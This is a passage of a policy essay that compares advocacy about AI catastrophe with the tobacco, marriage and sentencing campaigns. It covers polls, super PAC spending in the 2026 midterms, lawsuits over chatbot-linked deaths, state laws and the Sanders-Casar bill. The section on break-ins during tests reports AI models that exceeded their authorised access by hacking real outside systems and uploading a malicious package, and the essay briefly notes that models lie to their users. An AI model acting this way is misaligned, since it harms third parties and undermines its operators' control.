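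Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same agreement. In its October survey, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Support was highest among Democrats, at 74 percent, but 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents also wanted more. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which 64 percent thought the technology was moving too quickly.

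Navigator also measured salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026, 21 percent did, about the same as for crime or taxes but far below the 61 percent who chose inflation. Support for regulation was already high and rose by only six points over the same months.

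None of these polls can show how Republicans would react if their leaders united behind Trump's position. To find out, researchers would need to tell some respondents, chosen at random, that Trump opposed a rule, tell the others nothing, and compare their answers. The Navigator figures show how many Republicans would have to change their minds for AI to become an ordinary partisan issue, but not how easily they would change them.

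Politicians have already begun to divide by party over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that the overall results were mixed, but that on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. That could leave AI catastrophe advocates with a partisan divide over electricity and land that they did not choose.

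### The super PACs and the midterms

The clearest sign of an organised opposing camp is its money. Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs devoted to AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It is therefore pursuing through elections much of what the Senate rejected in July 2025.

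Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has money from the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money is not spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The nearest precedent in the tobacco campaign is Philip Morris's support for the 2009 bill, but no cigarette maker paid for a network of committees to elect its own regulators.

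Both networks run one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats, which suggests that neither expects a single party to deliver what it wants. Rouhandeh found, however, that by late October groups that favour the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

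The most expensive fight was within the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had helped write the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. The industry's network could say it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, but it did not gain an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

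After that primary, the networks became more cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million to help the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

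Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was mixed. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, who lost his seat to a Democrat backed by another pro-regulation committee. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favour his party. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports both results.

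Marques's defeat shows why the election results are weak evidence about AI. Five weeks before the election, voters in the Quinnipiac poll preferred a Democratic House by 51 percent to 39, and 61 percent disapproved of Trump. The Democrats then won control of Congress. A Republican in a close race was likely to lose whichever AI network had paid for the advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger about data centres helped the Democrats, and the ballot measures make this plausible. But people who vote against a data centre may be concerned about their electricity bills rather than AI.

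The midterms show that the AI industry's money frightened fewer politicians than its donors had hoped. Leading the Future had copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committees spent heavily in 2024 to defeat candidates who favoured regulation and deter other politicians from supporting it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

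### What is an unlikely ally worth when no party owns the issue?

Allies seem easier to find on AI risk than they were in the marriage campaign. A Republican who supported same-sex marriage in 2012 was defying his party, while one who voted against the AI moratorium in July 2025 voted with nearly the whole Senate. If party leaders have not taken a position, a campaign can approach legislators one at a time without asking any of them to break with their party.

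The Defense of Marriage Act shows the limits of being nonpartisan. Same-sex marriage was not yet a partisan issue in 1996 either, and most Democrats supported that law against it. When their party has no position, politicians take the one that looks safest, which may be to do nothing. The marriage campaign eventually had almost all of one party behind it, and it was much better off than when it had neither. AI advocates who fear becoming a Democratic cause may likewise be better off as one than with sympathizers in both parties who never pass a bill.

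The other answer is that the allies help less once found, because nobody has firm expectations about what a Republican will say about superintelligence. Bannon is famous but still a doubtful case, since he has attacked technology billionaires for years and a listener could take his speech as more of the same. This is largely true of Sanders too. The surprise on 15 September came from seeing the two of them together.

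That can still be useful, because someone who distrusts one of the two men may reason that a danger both accept is probably not an invention of either party. But it only helps persuade people that the danger is real. They will then want to know what to support, and the two speakers give opposite answers. Sponsors from both parties on one modest bill would therefore probably help more than another joint appearance by celebrities who agree that something must be done.

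The two answers also apply at different times. Before September 2026, Republicans who favoured AI regulation were easy to recruit, but their support was unremarkable. Now that Trump has called the danger a hoax, a Republican senator who supports compulsory oversight contradicts a president of his own party and may give up the larger share of the industry's money, so voters would have more reason to believe him. There will also be fewer such senators if the party follows Trump. Advocates who want a broad coalition should therefore recruit Republicans soon. Those who want a dissenter like Kriesel may have to wait for a party line to form, which they say they want to avoid.

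### Can organised support look manufactured?

Finding and organising allies takes money, and Leicht, writing in 2025 shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, thinks that money can undermine the campaign it funds. In his account, the campaign against the moratorium worked because senators believed the public opposition was genuine and the moratorium's supporters had no answer to it. If AI safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement among right-wing populists, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls against it back to the groups' funders. Leicht says senior Trump administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the large donors.

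According to Leicht, advocates of a mass movement reply that votes count no matter who inspired them. He answers that a politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about whether they represent a much larger number who haven't written to her. If an organisation has recruited and placed them, she learns little from them about anyone else, and she may start to doubt the people who wrote unprompted.

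This is a good account of how a politician might read her mail, but it gives too little weight to her other sources of information. By October 2026 she could look at several polls and the ballot measures on data centres. No advocacy group could plausibly have manufactured opinion on that scale, so evidence of organisation is less damaging than it was in 2025. Groups run a greater risk when they claim to know what the public wants done. Voters who oppose a data centre have not thereby asked for a treaty with China, and a lobbyist who says they have will deserve the suspicion Leicht describes.

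The older campaigns also suggest that a campaign can survive taking outside money. The marriage campaign had rich donors, but the couples in its advertisements were still real. The cigarette companies also had plenty of money, but they could not build a smokers' equivalent of the NRA. In these cases, whether the members would have cared without the organisation mattered more than who paid for it.

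Leicht comes close to this view, although he rejects a general AI safety movement. He prefers narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation against sexual images of children. Sentencing reformers had an ally of this kind in Prison Fellowship. Its volunteers visited prisoners for religious reasons, so opponents could hardly claim that the reform lobby had created the group.

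## Who are the victims, and does it matter that the worst harms have not happened?

Prison Fellowship's volunteers could meet the people they wanted to help, but AI catastrophe campaigners cannot, because the catastrophe has not happened. Sceptics regard this as a serious handicap. How serious it is depends on how victims help a campaign. They can attract sympathy. They may have legal standing, which is the right to sue over an injury that a court can remedy. Their stories can also show who caused the harm. A campaign may have some of these advantages without the others, as was the case with smokers.

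### Smokers in court

For decades, scientists could estimate how many people cigarettes killed but could not say which people. Smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but most smokers never got it and a few non-smokers did. People killed in this way are statistical victims, meaning that they are counted in an estimate but nobody can identify them individually. A company could therefore tell any jury that the patient in the case might have fallen ill anyway. The companies' lawyers also argued that smokers had chosen to smoke.

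Between 1954 and 1994 smokers brought hundreds of suits, and none of them collected damages. Rose Cipollone's family came closest. In 1988, four years after she died of lung cancer, a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000. Although she was an identifiable victim with a sympathetic story and an undoubted right to sue, the jury held her 80 percent responsible for her own illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the warning labels required by Congress protected the companies from some of the family's claims, and the family gave up.

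Evidence on secondhand smoke identified victims whom nobody could blame, because they had not chosen the risk. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported on about 91,500 non-smoking wives. Those whose husbands smoked heavily died of lung cancer about twice as often as those whose husbands did not smoke. These women were still statistical victims, but ten years later Norma Broin, a flight attendant who had lung cancer and had never smoked, led a suit against tobacco companies on behalf of non-smoking cabin crew. The companies settled in 1997 by paying $300 million to set up a medical research foundation. The attendants received no money directly but kept the right to sue individually.

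The states sued without putting forward any individual patient. They asked for the money they had spent on treating smokers, and taxpayers had not chosen to smoke. In 1994 Florida passed a law that let it use statistics to prove that cigarettes had caused the illnesses it paid for, and that stopped the companies from blaming the smokers. Florida settled in 1997 for more than $11 billion, far more than the Cipollone case had brought.

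This is only partly encouraging for AI advocates, because Florida's statistics described people who were already ill. Federal courts hear a case only if the injury has happened or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance, because the harm was not "certainly impending". A suit by someone who fears that superintelligence will kill her in ten years would probably fail for the same reason.

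### Plaintiffs and prisoners

Unlike Cipollone, Edith Windsor had an injury that could be measured exactly, that a single law had caused, and that a court could put right. She married Thea Spyer in Canada in 2007, and Spyer died two years later. The Defense of Marriage Act prevented the federal government from recognising their marriage, so the government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax. She would have owed nothing if Spyer had been a man. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Act that had led to the tax bill.

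Lawyers sometimes had to help people see that they had an injury of this kind. Jim Obergefell and his dying husband, John Arthur, had not been planning to sue. A civil rights lawyer, Al Gerhardstein, showed them a blank Ohio death certificate and explained that the state would record Arthur as unmarried. They could then ask for a correction to one line on a form instead of making a general complaint about unequal treatment.

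Sentencing reformers could seldom do this, because the long sentences they objected to were lawful. Alice Johnson had served more than 21 years of a life sentence for a first, non-violent drug offence when Kim Kardashian took up her case. Trump commuted her sentence in June 2018 and signed the First Step Act six months later. Johnson's story won reformers much sympathy but gave them no claim that a court had to consider. It is hard to say how much the story helped the Act, since senators of both parties had been negotiating versions of it for years.

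Len Bias's case shows the risk of the same method. He too was an identified victim, and his story helped produce the sentences that reformers later had to undo. A death can create a demand for action before anybody knows what caused it, and Congress may then act on a mistaken account, as it did with crack.

### How much does a name add?

People are more willing to help a particular person than people described only by statistics, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published the best-known experiment on it in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read figures about hunger in several African countries gave $1.14. A third group,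 who read about Rokia and also saw the figures, gave only $1.43.

Later research found a much smaller effect. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which means the choice of victim explained a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was clearer when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for her situation. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the 2007 experiment with 1,004 people and found no difference in how they responded to identified and unidentified victims.

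These experiments measured small gifts to strangers, so we cannot infer from them what Windsor or Johnson contributed. Unlike an experiment, a campaign may tell the same person's story for years, and reporters can interview her. But the sceptics' argument depends partly on audiences responding far more strongly to a person than to an estimate, and the evidence for that is weak. AI advocates probably lose less sympathy from lacking an individual victim like Rokia than the sceptics suppose. Their bigger disadvantages are that nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened and that they cannot point to a completed chain of events leading to one.

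### Deaths linked to chatbots

Other harms from AI do have identified victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In January 2026, all the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death.

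Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but the lawsuits against it may have been only part of the cause. The company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It owed more than $50 million, which would be a problem for a struggling start-up even without lawsuits.

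OpenAI faces many more cases. In June, Stan counted over 20 pending suits against the company in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). By 1 December, a California court was handling 33 such suits together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several of the suits concern teenagers. In a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing some of the families, a parent whose child died blames the company's freedom to talk to minors.

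The claims now go well beyond suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

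The company is arguing, much as the cigarette companies did against smokers, that someone else made the last decision and so the court should not hold the company responsible. That argument is weaker when the person who decided was 14, just as it was weaker against Broin. Lawyers therefore have a good legal reason, as well as an emotional one, to put children's cases forward.

As they did with tobacco, state governments have found a way to sue OpenAI without proving what caused each death. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and eight more followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. A state can usually win on a deception claim without proving that the deception killed a particular person. Dickerson (2026)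 reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September. Nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims.

If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that a leading AI company sold a product to millions of people without making it safe for the most vulnerable. That would be a reason to doubt the company's assurances about more powerful systems. A win would not show that AI could kill people on a large scale, and the likely remedies, such as age checks and parental consent, would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

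The states also describe the company's failure differently from AI catastrophe advocates. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat the chatbots' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate its users and keep them talking. On that account OpenAI got the behaviour it wanted, whereas catastrophe advocates worry about companies getting behaviour they did not want and cannot remove. Both may have happened, since a company could train a chatbot to please people and end up with more flattery than it intended. But a jury could punish OpenAI for deliberate manipulation without finding that it had lost control of its chatbots.

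### Break-ins during tests

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 bear more directly on control. In these incidents, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

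OpenAI has had similar trouble. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the incidents Florida has put before the court include a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, attempted hacks of American government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department's site. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of varying severity. They knew of no real-world harm from most of those they had examined.

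The cause of these incidents is much less open to dispute than the cause of the chatbot deaths, because the companies themselves say their models did it. An organisation whose systems a model has entered can probably sue. But very few people will sympathise with a software store as they do with Setzer's mother.

In 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44 percent of the mice developed cancers. The experiment identified no human victim, but it showed a way that smoking could cause disease. The break-ins are similar in this respect. They support one step in the argument for AI catastrophe by showing that a capable system, given an ordinary task, can go beyond what its operators authorised and explain away the evidence that should have stopped it.

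The models got access because somebody had misconfigured a test, and engineers can fix such mistakes. But the mistake did not make the models ignore signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and no company can count on never making a mistake. The more important limit of this evidence is that the models were pursuing tasks people had given them. Nothing in these four cases shows a model seeking power for its own purposes or hiding from its makers, and none of the cases came close to causing mass death. Wynder had studies of human lung cancer patients as well as his experiments on mice. AI advocates have no equivalent evidence for a catastrophe because none has happened.

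Advocates warning of AI catastrophe may not need proven victims to win. The European campaign against genetically modified crops succeeded without them. Incidents that cause little harm can still give regulators something definite to investigate, and they let advocates start from an event the companies admit rather than a prediction.

### Are present harms a way in?

Many organisers would rather start with harms that people already feel. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms, and thinks the disease is a small group of investors and executives gathering enormous, unchecked power. He also wants the people most affected to lead, because he thinks they will fight hardest. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network,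 cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Of the six themes covered, jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were relatively open to it, existential risk ranked only fourth.

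A method like this can only rank messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. Surveys cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found that around 60 percent of people were worried about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57 percent in their own five-country survey who were worried about AI's effect on jobs. The public does not seem to reject the larger danger, but people may find it harder to imagine, or doubt that they can do anything about it.

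The jobs messages are also less useful than their success suggests, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children were a better subject. The messages about them worked consistently, and people in the focus groups brought up Setzer and Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, without needing the danger explained. Online searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until newspapers reported such deaths in August 2025.

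But someone who searches for AI regulation after reading about Raine probably wants protection for teenagers. Leicht expects a movement built on such feelings to keep them but lose its original purpose. Related causes, such as hostility to technology companies or concern for the environment, are easier to explain and have more supporters, so they would gradually take over. Politicians could satisfy these supporters with rules that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

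He also points out that a safety movement would have trouble noticing that it had gone off course. Campaigners for safer roads can count deaths, and if seat belts do not bring the number down far enough, they can move on to speed limits. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from one year to the next. Some apparent victories may make things worse. If public pressure stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, the company may keep using it internally, where outsiders know less about it. The lack of victims to count makes progress hard to judge, and better storytelling would not change that.

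McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. Existential risk already ranks at the bottom of the public's concerns, so it may have little place on the agenda to lose. This reply is strong against advocates who would rather stay out of popular politics, but weaker against Leicht, who accepts narrow groups devoted to children or workers and objects to presenting them as a general movement for AI safety.

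Critics of AI catastrophe advocacy have the reverse worry, that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

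The experiments make it easier for the two sorts of campaigner to work together, because neither has to fear that the other will use up a fixed supply of public concern. But they don't settle the dispute between McCoy and Leicht. Hoes and Gilardi studied what individual readers worried about shortly after seeing a headline, whereas Leicht is talking about what organisations ask for and what legislators find time to pass. Although a voter can worry about both dangers at once, a legislator with one bill and a few weeks left in the session may have to choose between them.

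Florida's lawsuit shows how concerns about present harms and catastrophe might be joined. It began with a complaint about suicides, shootings and children, where the state could point to identified victims. On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order against OpenAI, citing the break-ins as well as the danger to minors. The order would stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In less than four months, a case about present harms had grown to include a request that many catastrophe advocates would support.

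That is good evidence for Sherman's side roads, though the request for outside guardrails followed several months of alarming news about the models. The deaths gave Florida a case in which it could raise that news, but they do not guarantee that the broader request will survive. If OpenAI offered to keep minors off ChatGPT in return for Florida dropping the rest, Uthmeier could accept and tell the state's parents that he had won.

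## What exactly is being asked for?

Florida's attorney general could settle for part of what he wants because his request has several parts. Of the older campaigns, only the marriage campaign made a simpler demand that its opponents had to either grant or refuse, though sceptics assume that all of them did. Even the marriage campaign's members had to argue among themselves before they settled on that demand.

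A bounded ask calls for one decision that an identifiable authority can make. Anyone can see when the authority has made it, and the request stays the same throughout the campaign.

| | One decision | Authority | Visible completion | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage equality | Yes | State courts, legislatures and voters, then the Supreme Court | Yes, when every state issues licences | Yes, after an early dispute |
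| First Step Act | One vote on a package | Congress and the president | Yes for the Act, no for the wider aim | No, the contents changed in negotiation |
| Tobacco control | No | Many, from city councils to Congress | No | No, campaigners kept adding demands |

### Marriage, sentencing and tobacco

In 1989 two senior lawyers at Lambda Legal, one of the main gay rights groups, disagreed in print about whether to pursue marriage at all. After Vermont created civil unions in 2000, the dispute became whether to accept those instead. Connecticut adopted them in 2005 and New Jersey in 2006, and many politicians who opposed same-sex marriage supported them. But Massachusetts's highest court had already told the state's senate in 2004 that civil unions would not satisfy its marriage ruling. Couples who had accepted the compromise could also explain what it lacked. In New Jersey, an official commission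 heard that some employers and hospitals did not treat civil partners as spouses, and in 2008 it recommended marriage.

The marriage campaigners could also choose which authority to ask. If voters in one state turned them down, they could go to a court or legislature in another.

The First Step Act was a negotiated package that served a larger aim. The version the House passed in May 2018 dealt with prisons and early release, for example by letting inmates earn time credits for completing courses. Many civil rights groups opposed it because it left sentences alone, which helps explain why nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats. Senators then added four changes to sentencing. They cut the mandatory minimum for a second serious drug offence from 20 years to 15, and for a third from life to 25 years. They let judges go below the minimum for more low-level offenders and stopped prosecutors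 from piling up 25-year gun penalties against people with no earlier gun conviction. The fourth change applied to prisoners sentenced under the old crack ratio and was the only one that helped people already serving their sentences.

Trump's signing of the Act was easy to observe, but the movement behind it still had much to do. The Act did not apply to state prisons, which held nearly nine in ten American prisoners.

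Tobacco control was never bounded in this sense. Congress took cigarette advertisements off television and radio in 1971 and banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988. It raised the federal tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01 in 2009. Meanwhile, cities passed smoke-free laws, states sued the manufacturers, and health groups asked Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

Campaigners once tried to win most of this together. In 1997 state attorneys general, with help from a leading anti-smoking advocate, negotiated a $368.5 billion national settlement with the tobacco companies. It would have combined payments, advertising limits and FDA authority, and given the companies some protection from lawsuits in return. Koop and other health leaders objected to that protection. The Senate bill that grew out of the deal fell three votes short in 1998. Campaigners then won many of its parts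 separately, some within months and FDA authority eleven years later.

A campaign can succeed without making a request with clear limits, so the sceptics' third difference is weaker than it looks. But AI advocates have made several kinds of request since 2023, and these requests differ greatly in how anyone could carry them out.

### A pause, then a prohibition

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the request was narrow and did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

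To carry out the pause, someone would have had to decide what made one model more powerful than another, preferably before a company had trained it. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key developers, but they did not say who would check. If the companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The letter asked for one decision, a pause in training, but it asked several competing companies to make it, and none of them could decide for the others. It would have been easier to tell when the pause had begun than when it should end, because six months was only a minimum and the signatories wanted safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The laboratories kept training despite the letter's 31,810 signatures.

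On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't mention a model or a number of months. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64 percent of Americans in the institute's own poll thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

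This request is more stable than the first because new models do not make it obsolete. But it names no authority, and nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or the public has bought in. The signatories also describe it differently. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Bannon signed too, although he and Sanders want opposite policies on China. The request may attract signatures from people who disagree because it leaves the hard choices to others.

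In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues tried to work out what the prohibition would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit.

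Governments would also have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and describe stages that could lead up to the agreement. Their plan is much more definite than the one-sentence statement, but it turns one prohibition into a long series of decisions by many governments.

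### What California and New York passed

State legislators have asked for less and got it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect the following January. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. CalMatters reports that large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain catastrophic risk assessments.

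New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the bill as drafted imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

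New York does go further in some respects. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

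These laws come closest to the kind of demand the marriage campaign made. Each required a single bill that the legislature clearly had the power to pass, and each has a known signing date. The demands were less stable, though, since the sponsors had to accept less than they first wanted. A bigger problem is that companies can fully comply with both laws and still build more capable systems. Marriage campaigners got what they wanted when the law changed, but a safety framework helps only if it changes what a company does.

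### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders's demands changed quickly during 2026. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. In August he wrote to the AI companies asking them to pause, and quoted their own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban.

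The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

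What is being asked for depends on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published with their first announcement, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, news reports said its definition covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability.

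The word "match" makes a large difference. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was already selling a banned product under the broader wording, while the narrower wording would let the company reply that Astra only equals people.

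The bill also forbids a list of abilities that Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include helping to design biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The permanent ban could therefore cover systems that nobody regards as superintelligent, unless the department interpreted deception narrowly.

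Judged by the four marks, the bill improves on the 2023 letter mainly by naming an authority. Congress can pass it with a single vote in each chamber, but those votes would settle a permanent ban, a temporary pause, a new department, criminal penalties and a foreign policy, so the bill looks more like the First Step Act than like the marriage campaign's demand. Everyone could see whether the president had signed the bill, but the ban would need enforcing for as long as anyone could build the forbidden systems. The bill's stability is hard to judge after three months, though Sanders's three different proposals in one year are not encouraging.

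Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban because he wanted "a more measured approach".

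Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Trump could veto a new version.

### Why a fixed demand may go out of date

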